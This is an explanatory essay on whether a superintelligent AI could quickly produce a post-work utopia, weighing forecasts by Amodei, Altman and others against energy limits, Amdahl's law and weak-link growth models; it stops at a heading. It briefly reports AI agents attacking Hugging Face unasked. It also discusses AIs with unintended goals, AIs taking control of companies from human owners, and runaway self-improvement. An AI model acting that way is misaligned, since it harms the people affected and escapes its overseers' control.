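# Could a superintelligent AI quickly produce a post-work utopia? Speed, energy and motive

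## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A post-work utopia is an imagined society in which machines do all the necessary work and everyone lives well on what they produce. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led many people to expect one within their lifetimes. The popular claim is roughly that engineers will build an AI that thinks much better than any person. This AI would solve the technical problems that people have not, including how to produce cheap clean energy, build capable robots and cure most diseases. Robots would then make whatever anyone needs, prices would fall towards zero, and within a few years nobody would have to work.

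Some researchers expect at least the technical part of this. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably have developed near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) "a year or two" after it gets to work. Epoch AI identifies two claims in such forecasts. The first is that automated research would quickly make the AIs themselves far better, which it considers quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build the new technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI thinks almost nobody has worked out how hard the particular technologies are to build.

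A utopia asks for more than technologies. Somebody has to supply the energy to make and run them, and somebody decides who gets the use of them. The popular claim therefore rests on four questions:

- Could the AI work out the technologies?
- How long would it take to build them on the scale of the world?
- How much energy would that need?
- Would the AI, or its owners, do it for everyone?

### Why working it out is not enough

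Answering yes to the question about technologies leaves the other three open, including the question of time. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds that space travel needs, and Epoch AI counts 41 years from his calculation to the first rocket in space. Arthur C. Clarke described a scheme for relaying signals by satellite about 19 years before it was achieved. Epoch AI uses both cases to show that careful calculation can run well ahead of engineering, though it concedes that it picked successes. The cases also show that a correct idea can take decades to put into practice. Some of that time presumably went to design work and finding funding, which an AI might shorten. The rest went to making and testing hardware, which is still necessary even when the calculations are correct.

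A clever enough AI would find better designs, which may need less energy, but melting steel and lifting loads take some minimum of energy whatever the design. The power stations that supply that energy also have to be built.

People have known how to generate electricity for well over a century, but who benefits from it still depends on who can pay. In 2026 the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the major economies adapted, while Bangladesh and Pakistan, which rely on imported gas and are much more sensitive to its price, had to cut their consumption. They had to do so even though people in both countries knew how to generate electricity.

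### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Cost matters because an AI that matched a human engineer but cost ten times the salary would change little. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" for a level between the two, at which an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Epoch AI uses this level because nobody knows how to model a mind much smarter than their own. If a billion AIs of expert level could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, so the estimate for the experts is an upper limit on the time a superintelligence would need. If the experts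 could not, the dispute narrows to what the additional intelligence would contribute.

All these definitions concern thinking, so an AI could meet any of them without controlling a single robot arm. Much of the disagreement about speed comes from this gap between the ability to think and the ability to do physical work.

Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity intend, which may not be the same thing. An AI that faithfully does what its owner wants is aligned in one sense, but if the owner wants to keep everything, the rest of humanity gains nothing from it. An AI might also have goals that no person intended. Either problem could keep the technology from benefiting everyone, and the two need different remedies.

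### Abundance, post-work and Bostrom's utopias

Material abundance is a state in which everyone can have the goods and services a wealthy person has today. Wealthy people already have warm houses, good food, doctors and travel, so we know how to provide these things. But present methods use too much labour, energy and material to provide them for eight billion people. Abundance in this sense would need cheap robots and cheap power, but probably no new physics. A cure for ageing is different because nobody can buy one today at any price.

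Post-work means that nobody needs to work for a living because machines do all necessary work. This is different from nobody being able to find work. If machines undercut every wage, nobody could find work, but people would still need jobs unless they received income some other way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) draws finer distinctions in *Deep Utopia*. He calls most earlier utopias "shallow". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that these still contain scarcity and sickness, but the government shares resources fairly and everyone has good free health care. A post-scarcity society goes further and has plenty for all. In a post-work society, machines do virtually every job. Bostrom's "post-instrumental" condition goes further still, and human effort has no practical purpose even outside a job.

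Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for *The Times of Israel*, illustrates this last step with Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world he would need to do neither. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, gives further examples from the book, including tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and brain editing that gives people new skills without study. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that AI might even be better at parenting.

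The Economist describes Bostrom's post-scarcity scenario as one where AI does all economically valuable work at near-zero cost. This description merges the absence of scarcity with the absence of work. Either could exist without the other, although machines that could do every job would probably make most goods cheap. A society with plenty for everyone might still ask its members to staff the hospitals for ten hours a week. If machines did every job but a few owners kept the output, most people might be poor.

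The popular claim requires abundance and post-work, but not the post-instrumental condition, which would take far more technology and raises different problems. Hammerton reports that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", which a good culture of leisure could solve, and spends most of the book on "deep redundancy", the question of what to live for when AI can do everything better.

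*Deep Utopia* also supports the popular claim less than its title suggests. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings, then asks what life would be like. The popular claim asserts that this will happen, a question Bostrom sets aside.

### Doubling times

Most estimates of how quickly machines could transform the world are doubling times. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage doubles at regular intervals. If it starts at N and doubles every T years, it reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty by about a million.

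Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the doubling time in years, roughly, so an economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. This shortcut becomes less accurate at high rates, where it is safer to use the exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal. At 30% a year, a figure that comes up in arguments about the economic effects of AI, the formula gives 2.6 years.

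The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), a standard annual compilation, puts growth in world energy supply at 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, supply would double in about 41 years. The review also reports that the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years, doubling roughly every 20 years. Solar generation has grown much faster, doubling roughly every three years. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from an energy think tank, records 256 terawatt-hours in 2015, 1,333 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2025.

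| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, at its 2025 rate | 41 years | 410 years |
| World economy, average of the past 75 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| Solar generation, 2015 to 2025 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Hypothetical machines that double their number yearly | 1 year | 10 years |
| Hypothetical machines that double their number monthly | 1 month | 10 months |

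The size of the starting stock matters less than the doubling time. An industry that starts a thousand times smaller needs only ten more doublings, which takes ten months if it doubles monthly and thirty years if it doubles as fast as solar power does. The last column should be read with caution, because ten more doublings of solar output would come to about 16 times the energy that humanity now uses from all sources. A rate that has held for ten years may not hold for another thirty, so every estimate of explosive growth has to include what would stop it and when.

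Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Epoch AI warns that GDP may be a poor guide here, because full automation could bring explosive growth in every ordinary sense while measured real GDP fell. Physical quantities such as machines and energy are less likely to mislead.

### Energy and power

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts. A large nuclear reactor delivers about a billion watts, or a gigawatt, and a thousand such reactors deliver a terawatt (TW).

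People often confuse energy with power, and the difference matters for a very large project. Suppose equipping the world with robots and factories took a total of 630 exajoules, an invented figure (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That equals one year of energy use at 20 TW, about humanity's current rate. The world could supply this energy in one year by stopping all other uses, or in twenty years by setting aside a twentieth of its supply.

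Official statistics give energy per year, and dividing by the roughly 31.6 million seconds in a year converts it to average power. The Energy Institute puts total world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 19 TW. The IEA's total is higher, at 655 exajoules or nearly 21 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). That figure is second-hand, but it fits the growth of 8 exajoules, or 1.3%, given in the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. The two totals probably differ because the organizations have different conventions about what to count. About 20 TW is a fair round figure for the world's primary energy, meaning the energy in fuel or other sources before anyone converts it.

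Electricity accounts for a much smaller flow, roughly 3.5 TW. The IEA puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, which averages 3.3 TW over the 8,760 hours in a year. Ember reports that renewables generated 10,730 terawatt-hours, or 33.8% of the total, which implies total generation of about 31,750 terawatt-hours, or 3.6 TW. Power stations use some electricity themselves and the wires lose some, which may explain most of the difference.

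Divided among eight billion people, these averages come to about 2,500 watts of primary energy and about 440 watts of electricity per person, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body uses.

A world running on electricity could live as it does now while generating less than 20 TW, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy in their fuel. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts the loss at roughly two-thirds for fossil fuels, which make up 86% of supply. If that is right, only 8 or 9 TW of the 20 is put to use. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third of the energy of a car with a combustion engine, according to the Energy Institute's review. Most of the conversion to electricity is still to come, however. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) cites an IEA figure that electricity met only 23% of final energy use (the energy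 that reaches consumers) in 2025.

### Where AI stands, and four views of what follows

In late 2026 the best AI systems are very strong in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer immediately. Robots and automated laboratory work are well behind, so progress has been slower in physical production than in intellectual work.

Four views of the popular claim have serious defenders. Optimists expect abundance to come fast because AIs would direct robots that build more robots. Epoch AI mentions Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that such an economy could double within weeks. Sceptics about speed reply that every large undertaking contains bottlenecks, steps that nobody can speed up and that delay all the others. Others worry that a superintelligence might transform the world quickly without having the goal of benefiting people. Some critics expect the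 AI to obey its owners, who would keep the output.

Some of these views can be held together. Someone can believe both that growth would be slow and that its proceeds would go to a few people. Rapid growth is also compatible with an AI that does not care about people, and would make such an AI more dangerous.

Optimists and sceptics about speed disagree mainly about how far thinking can replace experiments and how quickly an automated industry could copy itself. They also disagree about where the energy for each doubling of that industry would come from. The argument about motive depends on how much of its resources a superintelligence would need to provide for people. If the share were tiny, a slight concern for human welfare might be enough to secure abundance for everyone, but an AI with no such concern would have no reason to use even that much.

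## The case for rapid abundance

The optimists' argument has five premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. Intelligence is the scarce input to progress. Many problems in science and engineering remain open because too few able people work on them.
2. AI can supply this input in bulk. Anyone with enough computers can make many copies of a capable AI and run each one faster than a person thinks.
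3. AI improves AI. The copies do AI research, so the supply of intelligence keeps getting better and cheaper.
4. Cheap intelligence makes robots, energy and medicine cheap, because AIs design them and then run the mines, factories and laboratories that produce them.
5. Prices fall so far that nobody needs to work.

Few prominent optimists clearly defend all five, and they disagree widely about how long the sequence would take.

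### Why more intelligence might speed up progress

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) contains one of the most careful defences of the idea that intelligence is scarce. Amodei trained as a biologist and runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Economists ask how much a little more labour or land would help, and he asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Likewise, extra intelligence speeds up a task only if a shortage of intelligence is holding it back.

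He thinks such a shortage holds biology back badly. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes many more talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. A tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects began with little money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at the same time.

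Amodei adds that many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Some of those years, however, went on laboratory work that cleverer people would also have had to do. In the 1980s biologists had found only an unexplained repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and they did not confirm by experiment that it belonged to an immune system until 2007. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and students. Amodei's evidence makes a large speed-up plausible, but it does not establish that the speed-up would be tenfold.

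The researcher Carl Shulman's case depends less on genius. He argues that an economy grows when it adds more workers and equipment of the kinds it already has. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's largely because Japan has many times as many people, not because its workers are cleverer. Machines that matched skilled people could expand production in the same way. Shulman grants that intelligence has diminishing returns in some tasks. He says an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, but it could still run vastly more factories.

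### Labour at the price of electricity

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI for a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people, and they would not need sleep. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. He kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

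Shulman estimates what this labour might cost. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost a fifth of a cent an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If computers became as efficient as brains, an hour of expert work that now costs hundreds of dollars would use about that much electricity.

He then estimates how much of this labour the Earth could support. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of it would give each of eight billion people more than a million watts. A million watts could run 50,000 machines that each do the work of a brain, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body. One artificial brain working around the clock at $100 an hour would do nearly $900,000 worth of work a year. All 50,000 would do about $44 billion worth, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion.

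The dollar figure uses today's wages, which would collapse if so much labour came onto the market, so it measures an amount of work, not an income anyone would receive. It also assumes computers that nobody has built. Shulman suggests that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, may already do about as much computation as a brain, but it draws about 700 watts and costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 spread over five years, the chip costs about 68 cents an hour and its electricity only 7 cents, so most of the cost of machine thought still comes from manufacturing.

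Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) addresses this gap. Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so one cent of electricity would cover about 300 of them. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots by ordinary methods. Those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres. Shulman thinks such an economy could copy all its parts every few months.

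On this account, cheap intelligence and cheap robots depend on each other. Ordinary industry could supply the first generation of both, so this is not a flaw in the argument, but it means the price of intelligence cannot fall all the way to the price of electricity until the physical economy has changed. Energy may also run short. The episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* lists it among Altman's topics as "the binding constraint to chip-building".

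Altman wrote in 2025 that existing AI tools already helped researchers make better systems, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. He argued that progress would be quite different if AI could do a decade of research in a year or a month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Amodei heads an AI company and has a commercial interest in saying so, although he was arguing for a slowdown.

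### The compressed 21st century and its limits

Amodei derives his best-known forecast, the "compressed 21st century", from these premises. He expects the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. People might live to about 150. He also expects cures for most mental illness in the same period, but says the list isn't based on a rigorous method.

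He chose 5 to 10 years because he thinks intelligence would quickly stop being the scarce input. He names five other things that limit progress:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists would face the same shortage.
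- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes some minimum of energy.

Amodei expects AIs to find ways around many of these limits in time. They might develop cell tests that replace animal tests, or help to build a larger particle accelerator sooner. Only the physical laws are absolute. Some readers have objected that he has no grounds to be confident that the other limits would delay a much smarter AI for years. He does not prove that they would, but the objection does not show that the delay would be short, because finding a way around a limit may itself require experiments.

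He also explains why he expects progress to go ten times faster and not a hundred. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. These views are compatible, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 a year, because he expects a fixed delay. Suppose a cure needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the one before. However intelligent the analysis, that cure would take at least five years. But if AIs ran a thousand such projects side by side, a thousand cures could arrive together at the end of the fifth year.

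Amodei thinks clinical trials could also be much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Many trials take years because the drugs barely work, so only a very large study can detect the benefit. If AI designed drugs with large, obvious effects, he expects each would need about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several attempts within a decade.

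### Ten years or ten days

Amodei forecasts a moderate version of rapid abundance. He rejects the extreme version, in which a superintelligence transforms the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. Others do believe the extreme version. One enthusiast on an internet forum expected a universal basic income and a cure for ageing within days of a "friendly intelligence explosion".

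Ajeya Cotra's "year or two" from superhuman AIs to nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft falls between these versions. In the passage Epoch AI quotes, those AIs also develop even more powerful successors along the way. In 2025, Altman thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He speculated that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. He still expected the change to feel manageable to those living through it.

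The moderate and extreme versions need different things from the five premises:

| Premise | Decades of progress in 5 to 10 years | Transformation in days or months |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the scarce input | True of many important problems | True of nearly all problems, with little need for experiments |
| AI can be copied and run fast | Millions of copies at the level of top experts | Vast numbers of copies far above that level |
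| AI improves AI | Helpful but not essential | Essential, and almost immediate |
| Robots, energy and medicine become cheap | New designs appear within years, and existing industry can build many of them | Machines build more machines within days or weeks |
| Nobody needs to work | Can come later | Follows almost at once |

The two versions differ most on AI self-improvement. Amodei thinks AI will probably improve AI, but says in a footnote that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because smarter AIs would run into the same non-intellectual limits. His ten-year timeline would therefore still hold if self-improvement stalled soon after AI reached expert level. A transformation in days would require AIs so far beyond human experts that they could skip most of the testing.

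The extreme version also needs extraordinarily fast manufacturing. Going from Altman's first million robots to a billion takes ten doublings. To finish in ten days, the robots would have to double their number and their supplies of metal, chips and power every day, even if an AI completed every design on the first day. Doubling every six months would produce a billion robots in five years, which fits the moderate version.

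### From cheap goods to the end of work

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, has made some of the boldest promises about work. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that AI and robots would provide any goods and services people wanted, and that a job would become something like a hobby. He said this would require "universal high income", rather than the modest payments people usually mean by universal basic income. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used the phrase "radical abundance" in interviews in 2025 for what AI could bring if all goes well. Both phrases describe an outcome, with no calculation of how soon the world could produce such incomes or who would pay them.

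Other company heads expect abundance but don't expect work to end soon. Altman predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that people will find new ones. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. According to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that companies would become smaller and more numerous, with no fewer jobs overall.

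Amodei agrees with them only about the short term. He argues that while AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% makes the human worker more productive and expands to keep almost everyone employed. He also expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for some time. But in the long run he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds, and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. His moderate version of rapid progress therefore includes no date for a post-work society.

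Amodei does not promise material abundance for everyone within ten years either. He puts annual output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian countries sustained in the late 20th century. At that rate, with no population growth, $2,000 becomes about $12,400 after ten years, roughly China's level today. Reaching $75,000 would take about 20 years. Amodei accepts that the poorest countries would not fully catch up in the first few years. He is more hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

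### What the optimists said in 2026

Altman became more cautious about timing during 2026. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) reports that in May he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast white-collar jobs would vanish. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that the economy had "so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he concluded, according to Gizmodo. He had expected disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

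These remarks concern how quickly businesses adopt AI, which falls under the human constraints on Amodei's list. They count against the idea that cheap intelligence will soon lead to cheap goods, at least while people still decide what to buy and how to work, but they don't weaken the claim that AI could make discoveries quickly. Altman welcomes the delay because he thinks it will make the transition smoother.

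In September, Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance". But two developments had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. He saw recursive self-improvement starting across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of progress, first among democracies and then worldwide. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment.

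Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Hassabis as a supporter, and reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's response was hostile. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed a complete pause.

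Amodei can support such limits without abandoning his forecast for medicine, because the forecast depends little on AI improving AI, and a delay of a year or two is short compared with a decade. The faster forecasts get their speed from AI improving AI, so the limits would remove the source of that speed. The delay might also have to be much longer than a year or two. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If he is right, reaching abundance safely will mean waiting for alignment research as well as engineering.

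### The unstated premise about who benefits

All five premises lead to cheap production, but abundance for everyone also requires that whoever controls the machines, whether people or the AIs themselves, wants everyone to have a share. Shulman's million watts per person is an average, and one owner could in principle hold all the energy. The Cotra passage that Epoch AI quotes covers only what the AIs could invent.

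In his essay, Amodei openly assumes that "everything goes right" and treats misaligned AI as a separate subject. Even on that assumption, he is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent technologies. He says that fast growth in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that people will probably have to fight to prevent exploitative outcomes.

Altman also states conditions, though more briefly. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, "and good governance", we could theoretically have anything else. His plan is to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the essay tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is bad. Altman has since put more emphasis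 on the risk of concentrated power. In August 2026 he said he expected "incredible human prosperity" if power did not become concentrated, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026).

In October, Sam Altman described three possible endgames for AI to OpenAI's employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reports that governments might create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, or the leading laboratories might merge their work in a joint organisation. In the third ending, which Altman called "terrible", one company would gain enough power from its self-improving AI to shut out all its rivals. The technology in that case might be just as productive as in the others.

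OpenAI has also proposed ways to share the gains. Centrum.cz's *Jak změní AI práci v Česku?* describes a 13-page policy paper, published by the company in April 2026, that recommends a public wealth fund paying dividends to citizens, higher taxes on profits and automated work, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. These recommendations have no legal force. The proposal for a fund suggests that OpenAI does not expect cheap production to benefit everyone automatically.

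Zuckerberg says less on this point. In the passage CBS News quotes, he writes that everyone can share in the future's abundance, citing earlier technologies that spread prosperity. Meta promises free or cheap access to its AI tools, which would help people who can earn money with them but would not give anyone a share of what automated factories produce.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay whose author speaks only for himself, extends the problem to the owners. He imagines companies in which AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers would then slow a company down, so competition would push even owners who would have preferred to share the gains to hand over control. He writes that people might still benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard, but they might also become steadily less relevant, with little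 influence over what the machines produced or for whom.

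## The case that bottlenecks would make the change slow

People who expect a slow transformation can still accept that AI will make thinking almost instant. As thinking gets faster, bottlenecks such as waiting for an official's approval or for concrete to set take up a larger share of the total time, until speeding it up further makes almost no difference.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and the resulting formula carries his name. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

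speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten remain, so the whole project goes about ten times faster. Making the AI another million times faster would save only those two hours. If AI could speed up 99 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project would go 91 times faster.

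The law applies to a fixed list of steps. A clever engineer might drop a slow step or run it alongside the others, and Amodei expects AIs to do this with many of the limits he names. So the law doesn't prove that change will be slow. But if steps that can't be sped up take even 1% of the original time, the whole process can become at most 100 times faster, and an optimist who expects more has to explain how AIs would get around those steps.

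Bottlenecks could also slow AI's self-improvement, on which the fastest forecasts depend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, computing power and data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses figures from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power in research. In a version of its model that allows for the growing size of experiments, thinking can hardly replace computing power at all, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve little. This result depends heavily on the choice of model, so the question is still open.

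### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies a similar idea to whole economies, treating production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is zero, extra output from one task is useless without more of the others, like extra car bodies without wheels. When σ is one or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. When σ is between zero and one, the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output.

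According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Michael Kremer named a related model after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The failure of these rubber seals in 1986 was enough to destroy the shuttle, however well its other parts worked.

If Yᵢ is the output of task i, the standard formula for total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

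With two tasks and σ = 1/2, this reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. If a machine then makes the first task's output infinite, the total rises only to 2.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what this implies for AI. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP then grows by a factor of

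(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 1/2, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work worth a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from a recent essay by Jones, in which automating half of all inputs adds 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

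These results depend heavily on σ. For the same third of GDP, the gain is 14% when σ is 0.25, 50% when it is 0.5 and 238% when it is 0.75. Nobody has measured σ well for the tasks that AI might take over. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but that range is for a slightly different quantity, how easily equipment as a whole replaces labour as a whole.

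### If people must still do one task in twenty

The formula also assumes that people whose work machines take over do nothing useful afterwards. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that if people must still handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He thinks somebody will probably have automated the last task by then.

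Amdahl's law gives Binder's figure of 20 when p is 95% and s is infinite. A sceptic can call that a ceiling, but it is more than the factor by which the world economy has grown in the past 75 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a second formula for the case where people and equipment can move freely to the remaining tasks. The table applies both formulas to an economy where machines do 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity.

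| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Growth in output if nobody moves | Growth in output if freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.7 | about 1,100-fold | about 22,000-fold |

The larger numbers assume infinitely productive machines, so they are not forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. But moving workers multiplies the result by 20 in every row of the table. Much of the apparent conflict between Binder and the weak-link economists comes from the assumption about whether workers move.

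Workers may not move between jobs as freely as Binder's argument requires. If the remaining work is nursing or electrical work, redundant drivers and accountants would need training, and some would never do the new work well. Extra workers also can't shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as waiting to see how patients respond to a drug. The twentyfold figure is about how much an economy can produce, not how quickly any one new technology could arrive.

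Binder adds that an industrial economy could grow fast even if AI never replaced doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because its growth depends on construction, machining and assembly. That seems right about factories, but material abundance includes services such as medical care, so tasks that hardly matter to industrial growth could still delay a utopia.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how industries that improve quickly can shrink as a share of the economy. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce and earn far more per hour, so concert halls must pay musicians enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call the cost disease.

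A sector can become far more productive and still make up only a small share of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that American agriculture, once a huge employer, now produces less than 1% of GDP. People eat only so much, so they spent most of the savings from cheap food on other things. Information technology also remains below 5% of the American economy, according to a chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), even though a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s. The economy grew by about 2% a year per person throughout that period.

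Aghion and colleagues show that automation could continue for a very long time without raising the growth rate. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated goods become so cheap that they never account for more than about a third of GDP, and workers still receive the other two-thirds even when they perform hardly any of the tasks. Growth stays steady because it depends on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

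Cost disease is mainly a claim about prices and shares of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that physical production could expand enormously whatever happens to those shares, and Binder makes the same reply. If steel output rose 100-fold and its price fell by 99%, spending on steel would not change, but there would be 100 times as much steel. The quantity matters more for material abundance. Cost disease would hurt people who needed services that only other people could provide and who had no well-paid work.

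### What the weak-link model predicts

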